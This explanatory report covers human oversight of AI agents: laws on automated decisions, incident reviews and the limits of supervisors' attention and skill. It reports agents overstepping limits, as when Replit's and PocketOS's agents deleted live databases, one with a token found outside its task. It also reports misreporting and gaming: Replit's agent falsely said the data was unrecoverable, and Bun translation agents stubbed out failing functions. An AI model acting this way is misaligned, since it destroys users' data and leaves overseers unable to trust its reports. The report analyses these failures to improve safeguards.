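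The law also does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer could skip the review and the notice by saying that the score was only one of several considerations. To make this harder, the law puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so a large employer may worry more about the cost and publicity of a case.

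European data protection law has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the result.

Arbitrators, who settle disputes privately in place of a judge, face the strictest version of the duty. SB 574 forbids them to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) notes that a Quebec court had already annulled an arbitrator's decision for that reason.

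### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets more detailed requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers. An ordinary coding agent would not normally qualify. Article 14 requires the company that develops a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the requirements might work like this:

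| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Notice that it ranks everyone with a career break near the bottom |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Read some applications before looking at the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of success in the job |
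| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the system ranked low |
| Stop the system safely | Turn off the ranking and sort applications by hand |

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, including in policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

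Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

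Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have. An employer could give a recruiter full training and the power to overrule the ranking, then assign her 500 applications in an eight-hour day, leaving less than a minute for each. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how much is enough.

These duties were set to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

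### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to a system is often blamed for its failures, even when they had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

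One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled a plane they could have kept flying. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish emphasises that automation had left them with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency, much as Bainbridge had warned.

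A later outcome in the United States also fits her argument. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to prevent inattention, which is predictable in someone monitoring a self-driving car.

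The lawyers sanctioned for false citations don't fit Elish's description well. In *Lnu*, the unlicensed writers were closest to the AI tool, but the judges disciplined the attorneys who could have read the cases and refused to file. In *Flycatcher*, the client had the least control, and it lost its case because of its lawyer's research.

Personal responsibility also gives the person signing some bargaining power. An auditor who must answer for the accounts has a good reason to demand another day to check them. This works less well if the employer can easily find someone else to sign, so the employer should share the responsibility. SB 574 makes law firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' sanctionable violations, according to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026). SB 947 penalises the employer, and the EU AI Act's duties fall on the companies that develop and use the systems. If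 an insurer gives a doctor one second per claim, the insurer should answer for the errors the doctor misses as a result.

### Whether to use the tool at all

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raises a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected the official's discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviewed suggested that people mostly could not.

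If he is right, such rules can do harm. An agency can introduce a flawed tool, point to the official who reviews each decision, and reassure the public without making the decisions better. The agency and the vendor can also blame the official for mistakes. Cigna's case shows how this could happen in a private company. State rules already required a doctor's review, and Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on every denial.

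Green proposes requiring institutions to justify a tool before they use it. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. That justification would then have to be open to public review, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that people's performance depends heavily on how an organisation arranges the work. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers while doing far fewer readings. Green can accept this, because he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence first.

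A human reviewer can also be useful without catching many of the system's errors. The delivery driver with the faulty scanner needs someone who will listen to his explanation and can cancel the dismissal. A rule requiring a human decision gives him that person, if the reviewer has the authority to change the result. Testing the tool in advance would not replace the reviewer, because no test will cover every equipment fault.

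Prior approval could also delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials who now do the job, and nobody asks them to prove their accuracy first. Extending public approval to every private employer's software would be hard. The EU AI Act includes a weaker version of Green's idea. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private ones, including certain lenders and insurers, must assess its effects on people's rights. They must also describe their plans for human oversight and notify a regulator, but they do not have to prove that the overseers catch errors.

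For private companies, the more practical part of Green's proposal is the demand for evidence. An insurer could give its doctors past claims, including some that were wrongly denied, and measure how many of the wrongful denials they recognise in the time they would have at work. At Cigna, that would have been 1.2 seconds a claim, if ProPublica's figure is right.

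## Correcting AI work and changing the rules after failures

The person responsible for AI work has to correct it when it is wrong. Suppose the developer at the online shop finds that the agent's checkout code adds tax before subtracting the discount. She can explain the fault and let the agent try again, or rewrite the calculation herself.

### Retrying or fixing by hand

If the agent is still running, she should stop it before she decides. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the hosting company Railway observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes does more damage trying to fix the first error.

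In the diagram that Park and colleagues built from developers' work, a developer who sends a corrective prompt goes back to watching the agent or waiting for it before reviewing the result again, while one who fixes the work by hand goes straight to the review. Prompting the agent again may take longer overall, but it leaves the developer free to do something else in the meantime.

Prompting the agent again makes sense when it lacked information. One participant said that most of their follow-up prompts supplied something they had forgotten to mention, and that the agent usually fixed an ordinary bug once they reported it. Fixing the code by hand makes sense when the change is small or when the developer expects to have to explain it several times. One Reddit user found it "mentally much less taxing" to write the code than to keep prompting for the same result. In the threads that the team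 tagged by stage, 127 passages were about corrective prompts and 40 were about fixes by hand, though people may find prompts more interesting to write about.

Retrying repeatedly can also cause new faults. Another developer described an agent that drifted beyond its task during a long session because each fix built on assumptions it had made in earlier fixes.

A failed retry is evidence that the next one may fail too. Suppose that 70% of faults are easy and 30% are hard, that each retry has a 90% chance of fixing an easy fault and a 10% chance of fixing a hard one, and that the developer can't tell which kind she has. The first retry has a 66% chance of working. If it fails, the fault is probably hard, so a second retry has only a 26% chance, and a third has 12%. If each retry takes ten minutes of her time and a fix by hand takes 30, a retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success is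 above one in three. With these invented numbers, she should let the agent retry once and, if that fails, fix the fault herself.

She can also undo the agent's changes and start again with a better prompt, which removes the wrong assumptions along with the faulty code. Some developers automate the retries by having a second agent review the work and send it back until it finds no faults. They have to decide beforehand when to stop, and a limit of two or three attempts seems sensible for the same reason.

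### Turning a correction into a rule

A developer who keeps making the same correction can save effort by making it permanent. One Reddit user sees a repeated instruction as a sign of "a missing hook", since a hook would apply it automatically.

The developer at the shop could add a line to the standing instructions telling the agent to subtract discounts before adding tax. This takes a minute, but the agent may overlook it. A test is more dependable. It could apply a $20 discount code to a $100 purchase with 10% tax and fail unless the total is $88. She could then add a hook that runs the test whenever the agent edits the checkout code. One developer in Park and colleagues' threads uses such a hook to run the narrowest relevant test after each edit, so that a fault shows up before the agent makes three more edits on top of it.

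Tests suit mistakes that a program can recognise, while written rules suit matters of judgement, such as how to phrase an error message. Neither is enough for mistakes that would do serious harm the first time, because a test may find the fault after the damage is done and the agent may ignore the rule. Several companies learned this from failures that later became public.

### Two deleted databases

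In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building with it for nine days. The database held 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

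The main cause was that Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which the customer had not realised. When the database returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands, and nothing stopped them from reaching the business's records. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. After an accident, looking up the recovery options or asking the vendor is therefore safer than relying on the agent.

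Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit first released the separation as a trial version and planned a wider release over the following weeks, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, and its guide to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots of both code and connected databases. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, because it lets users talk to the agent safely but doesn't prevent changes made in other modes.

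Nine months later, an agent deleted a live database at another company, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's test system when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

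The agent searched for an access token, a credential that lets a program use a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

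Railway later recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make that option obvious. Either way, Crane had left a token on the computer without knowing how much access it gave.

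The other cause was an inconsistency in Railway's product. Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it through the website, but deleted it at once if a program sent the same request directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to both, and cited the agent's deletion as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token permissions clearer.

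Another customer had already run into the same inconsistency. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made on the website. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent was involved. The danger was visible in an ordinary support request, but Railway changed the rule only after a much more public loss.

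### Amazon's disputed incidents

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, failed after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before its changes take effect. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

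Amazon blames user error, a wrongly configured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. AWS still added several safeguards, including requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

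These accounts are largely compatible, despite the dispute over blame. The faulty role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper is right, the agent chose to carry it out. A person with the same role could have done the same. But a supervisor also needs to know whether agents choose such drastic solutions more often than people do, and calling the event user error does not answer that.

Amazon's retail business had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The newspaper had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the failures. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second left this out.

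*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, citing a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. But Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

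Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the sign-off rule is right. Treadwell may have described a plan that the company never adopted, but that is a guess. Such a rule would take a lot of time in any case. A senior engineer who had to approve ten changes a week from each of six colleagues, at 15 minutes per change, would spend 15 hours a week on approvals. The rule would also work only if the senior engineer knew that the advice was out of date, and they might not discover that by checking only the code.

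### A pause at OpenAI

Replit and Railway could each identify a particular action to prevent, but OpenAI's problem, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), was less specific. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's behaviour. Before restoring limited access, it also gave users more control and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

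Monitoring a sequence of actions can reveal a problem that is not visible in any single one. An agent might read a customer list, copy it into another file and send that file to an outside service. A check that evaluates each step separately could allow all three. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so a company also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and a way to pause the system or reverse what it has done.

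### Reviewing an incident

An incident review should explain what happened well enough for the organisation to prevent it from happening again. Amazon says its Correction of Error process, which it has used for more than two decades, covers incidents whether or not they affected customers. This breadth is useful for AI agents, because an accident in a test system can reveal the same weakness as one in a live system while doing much less harm.

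The reviewers need the commands that the agent ran, the access it had and the instructions it received. The agent's explanation afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of its conduct when a user demands one, whether or not the account describes what led to the action. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, though the list may not show why the agent acted. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the user could restore the data, which is much easier to check.

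For PocketOS, a review might ask these questions:

- Why did the agent have a token that could delete live data?
- Why did Railway carry out the deletion without asking a person?
- Why did the backups disappear with the database?
- Why did it take days to recover data that Railway still had?

Each answer calls for a different fix. Stronger rules would probably have achieved little in either case, because PocketOS's project already had explicit safety rules and Lemkin had typed his warnings in capitals. But they would be the obvious response if the review stopped at "the agent broke its rules".

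A review should also produce a change that someone can test, not just a reminder to staff to be careful with tokens. PocketOS could create a disposable storage volume and try to delete it with every credential the agent can reach. If any attempt succeeds, the company still has a problem.

### Which remedy would have worked

The remedies fall into four groups. The table gives a hindsight judgement of what each would have done in the four cases. For Amazon's retail business, it counts only the one AI-related incident.

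| | More human approval | Narrower access | Reversible operations | Better monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could have prevented it, if the database had refused commands without approval | Would have prevented it | Rescued the data afterwards | Probably too slow |
| AWS | Could have prevented it, if the agent had been unable to bypass the two-person rule | Would have prevented it | Might have shortened the outage | Might have shortened the outage |
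| Amazon retail | Only if the approver knew the advice was outdated | Would not have stopped the bad advice, but limits on how far a change spreads would have reduced the harm | Might have shortened the outage | Might have shortened the outage |
| PocketOS | Could have prevented it, if the agent had been unable to approve its own request | Would have prevented it | Would have made recovery quick | Too slow for a nine-second deletion |

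Narrower access looks best, since it would have prevented all three deletions, but a policy of least privilege would have helped only if somebody had also checked what the agent could reach. In each case, the agent had more access than the people responsible realised. SaaStr's team did not know that the test and live databases were the same, Crane did not know what his token could do, and AWS had set up a role wrongly.

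Reversible operations still help when that check fails. Railway's delay now protects customers who have never thought about tokens, whether a person, a program or an agent sent the request. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But the delay can run out before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used archive at six on Friday evening, the data may be gone when someone next opens it at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. A delay also gives little protection if the agent's own account can cancel the delay.

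The other evidence on human approval suggests caution about requiring more of it, though that is the easiest remedy to announce. In Anthropic's controlled study, people stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands. They might do better with a request to delete a live database, especially if they see one only once a year. Crane wants providers to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to a person's phone. That would at least have put the decision to someone at PocketOS, but they would still have needed to know that the volume held live data.

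Monitoring comes last in these four cases because the damage happened quickly. It may be the most useful of the four safeguards when problems build up over hours, as they can in the long tasks OpenAI described. A person watching for unusual behaviour can stop problems nobody foresaw, while approval lists, access limits and undo features mostly guard against dangers somebody has thought of.

### Incidents the public never hears about

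Incidents that reach the press are a biased sample of failures. A deleted database makes a clearer story than an agent that overpays a supplier by 2% every month, even if the overpayments add up to a larger loss, because the deletion takes seconds and has an obvious victim and culprit. Lemkin and Crane also chose to publicise their cases, and the Amazon incidents became news because the Financial Times obtained information from inside the company. By contrast, the customer who lost a volume on 13 April got a short reply on a support forum.

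Public databases of AI incidents only partly correct for this, because they draw on the same coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS includes a Tom's Hardware article, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss as a consequence, although Railway recovered the data. In the Amazon dispute, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* similarly presents the senior sign-off rule as fact and leaves out Amazon's denial.

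The four cases therefore can't show which kind of failure is most common. A company that set its priorities from news reports would protect its databases well but might never look for small, repeated errors. A company's own record of corrections, including mistakes caught in time, is a better guide to what usually goes wrong in its work.

### Extending trust again

After a failure, an organisation has to decide when to restore the agent's earlier permissions. SaaStr recommends starting agents with minimal permissions and widening their access as they prove reliable. To do this, a team needs a record of results, a trial period, a definite next step and a stated condition for tightening the limits again.

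Suppose that the online shop's invoice agent drafts a duplicate payment and the head of accounts notices it only after she has released the money. She adds a check for duplicates, then restarts the agent under closer supervision. The agent still prepares 600 drafts a month and still cannot release payments, so the stages concern how many drafts she checks before releasing them:

| Stage | What she checks | When she moves to the next stage |
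|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every draft | After a month with no serious error |
| 2 | Every draft over $1,000, plus 100 others chosen at random each month | After three months without a trigger |
| 3 | Every draft over $5,000, plus 100 others chosen at random each month | No further stage |

She also sets two triggers for returning to an earlier stage. If she finds two errors in a month's random sample, she goes back one stage. If a payment goes to the wrong recipient, she stops the agent, reviews the incident and returns to the first stage.

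Setting the first trigger at two errors is a compromise between missing a worse agent and needlessly tightening the limits on a better one. If 0.5% of the drafts are wrong, which she might accept, she will find two or more errors in the sample in about 9% of months and tighten the limits needlessly. If 3% are wrong, she will find two or more in about 81% of months. With a trigger of one error, she would detect the worse agent in about 95% of months, but she would also tighten the limits on the better one in about 39%. These figures assume that she notices every error in the drafts she checks.

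She should write the triggers down before the trial begins. After several good months, the shop will rely on the time the agent saves, and someone will argue that the latest error doesn't count. Limits also tend to loosen without a written scheme. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as beginners did, and no one had to decide first that its record justified this.

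A good record is weaker evidence of safety when the danger is rare. If an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks, it has a 94% chance of completing 600 tasks without doing so. The record also covers only what the agent had permission to do. Thousands of correctly drafted payments are no evidence of how an agent would use the power to release them. Before giving an agent more access, a workplace should estimate the most the agent could lose in a day and keep that amount tolerable, however good its record is.

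There is little evidence that staged schemes reduce harm. SaaStr's recommendation is based on one bad experience as a customer, and OpenAI's return to limited access reflects one company's judgement. Meta has more experience. It normally requires 60 days without an incident before agents working under a given set of instructions can merge code without review, but its published results don't isolate the effect of the waiting period. Park and colleagues leave the question of which supervisory practices work better to future research.

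To test staged access directly, researchers would randomly assign similar tasks to agents with staged access and agents with full access from the start, then count the harmful outcomes. If full access caused harm in one task in 1,000 and staged access halved that rate, they would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The online shop would need about 13 years to process enough invoices for both groups, so the evidence will have to come from companies that run agents on a much larger scale.

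## Keeping supervisors able to supervise

Staged access for the invoice agent works only if the head of accounts still notices errors herself. Whether she does depends on how many agents she has to follow, how long she has been concentrating, and how much she remembers of the work she no longer does by hand.

### How many agents one person can follow

Researchers who study robots call the number of machines one operator can manage the fan-out. *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives an upper limit for it. Applied to AI agents, the formula is

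agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time it then needs) + 1.

If a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's attention, she can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. While one works, she attends to the other four, then returns to the first just as it stops.

Real agents finish at less regular times, so two may need her at once and a few minutes later none may. She also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. The table shows results for five agents from a standard queueing model in which running times and attention times vary randomly around their averages, following exponential distributions.

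| | Average wait for the developer | Agents running at any time | Share of her time taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents finish in perfect order | None | 4.0 | 100% |
| Agents finish at random | 6 minutes | 3.2 | 80% |
| Agents finish at random, and she needs 3 extra minutes per switch | 15 minutes | 2.3 | 93% |

If she supervised three agents instead of five, with the same switching time, an average of 1.8 would be running and she would have over a quarter of her time free. The fourth and fifth agents therefore add about half an agent's work and use up most of that free time.

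*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found a similar problem in a simulation of drone control. Including waiting times reduced the number of drones one operator could manage by up to 67%. The largest delays arose because operators lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them.

The formula has another weakness when the work needs careful review. If the developer skims each result in two minutes instead of reading it for five, her fan-out rises from 5 to 11, although her supervision has got worse. Longer runs may not increase fan-out much. If an agent works for 40 minutes and produces twice as much to review, she needs ten minutes to read it, and her fan-out is still 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5.

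### One engineer and 64 agents

A person can supervise far more agents by not attending to each one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate Bun, a large program he created for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's models before release, so this is a company's account of its own product.

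Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In a typical one, an agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. If one person checked each of the 64 agents for five minutes in turn, each agent would run unattended for more than five hours between checks. Sumner watched the workflows instead, and when he saw a problem, he had Claude change the workflow's instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

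About two minutes after he started translating all 1,448 files, agents began interfering with each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

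Three things made the work unusually easy to check. Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux, and they could run unchanged against the new version because they weren't written in Zig. The old program showed what every part of the new one should do. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, listed the remaining errors, about 16,000 at one point, so Sumner could see whether the agents were making progress.

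Sumner also spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on the rest. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies. Before merging the result, he confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, and he read much of the old and new code side by side. He could not have read it all, because the final change added just over a million lines, or about 64 for every minute of the 11 days and nights.

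By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig always carried out the step, but Rust dropped it from the release build, which broke a page-refresh feature. A person or agent reviewing two nearly identical lines can easily miss this kind of fault.

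Nineteen is a small number of faults for a program of this size, though it includes only those people had noticed. The software was already in wide use by then. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found that version's number in his own copy of Claude Code. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at customer prices. Sumner estimates, without a direct comparison, that the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year.

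Most tasks don't come with a working example of the right answer. The discount field, for example, has no old checkout page with correct discounts to compare against, so the developer would have to write most of the tests herself. A firm that wants one person to supervise dozens of agents should therefore look for jobs like Sumner's, such as moving old records to a new system, where a program can compare the new records with the old ones.

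### Attention as the bottleneck

Agents have spread across the whole of Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

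Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced, before deciding what to do about it. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Employees respond by doing more "meta-work", which means monitoring the agents' progress and building tools that show what they are doing. They also spend more time with each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though a fast-growing company might have more meetings anyway.

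Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the agents in the report spend more time waiting for people than working, but that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. It clearly matters for a drone operator, because a waiting drone burns fuel and may crash, but a coding agent that waits overnight uses almost no computing power. If managers treat the agent's waiting time as waste, they will push people to answer faster, and the easiest way to do that is to read less.

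It is hard to tell from the press coverage how long agents wait for human input. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for it, and Hochstein's reading is closer to this than to Quiroz-Gutierrez's. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says this waiting causes 80% of the delays, which could be true even if an agent worked nearly all day.

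Anthropic is an extreme case, with expert staff, early access to its own models and a commercial interest in showing that agents are useful. But its experience is a warning to other firms that plan to add agents without adding time to supervise them. The load per reviewer had already doubled at the company whose merged pull requests He and colleagues studied, a milder form of the same problem.

### Fatigue

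Consultants at Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced "AI brain fry", the survey's term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond what their minds could handle. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or slower decisions. A finance director who had spent a long time revising work with AI could no longer tell whether the work made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

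The 14% is the share of people who said they had ever felt this way from using or overseeing AI, so it doesn't measure how many supervisors are exhausted on a normal day. Other answers relate more directly to oversight. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that work requiring sustained monitoring of AI took more mental effort and was associated with more fatigue and information overload. But people who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout, a separate condition caused by chronic stress at work.

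Reported productivity rose with the number of AI tools people used, up to three, and then fell. Tired workers reported more mistakes, both small and serious, and were more likely to want to leave their jobs. Workers felt less mental fatigue if their managers made time for questions about AI, but more if they thought the company expected extra output because of AI.

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* says that brain fry can increase errors, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. A demanding job may lead someone to have more tools, more fatigue and more mistakes. Tired people may also remember their mistakes more readily. The survey is mainly useful for showing what to investigate, and it suggests that firms should count monitoring as work when they assign workloads.

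The evidence on how long people can concentrate is mixed. Attention faded quickly in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited and among the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. But results from breast screening are more encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with about 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres. Two people read each batch of mammograms. In half the batches, the second person read them in the opposite order, so that the two readers would not both be tired when they reached the same images. Reversing the order made no significant difference to the number of cancers found.

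One explanation is that the readers never became tired enough for the order to matter. The median batch had only 35 examinations, and each required a decision, so the work was unlike watching a display on which nothing happens. The readers were trained specialists who knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. A developer who gets 50 trivial permission prompts in a row has much less reason to stay alert. Shorter batches of decisions that matter may help more than reminders to pay attention.

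### Whether skills survive

An alert supervisor can still lack the knowledge to judge the work. The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious areas on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

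| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided work is large, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

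Others doubted that three months with AI could erase years of skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than before, although trials generally find that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

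The study doesn't settle which, and it also can't distinguish a lost skill from a new habit. A doctor who has learned to wait for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the marks are missing, but could recover quickly once they noticed they were doing this. A hospital might fix the habit with a reminder, but a lost skill needs practice.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the plane's position without the usual display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of software,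 a developer who delegates everything may still write a correct line of code years later but struggle to work out why a whole system is misbehaving, and supervisors need that diagnostic skill more.

### Learning a skill with AI

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The research was done at Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in this result.

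The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which is probably how they learned to find faults. Some people learned well with AI too. Those who asked it for explanations, or had it write code and then made sure they understood the result, scored far better than those who handed over the whole task. But they chose their own approach, so they may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a short task with a chat assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of months of work with an agent.

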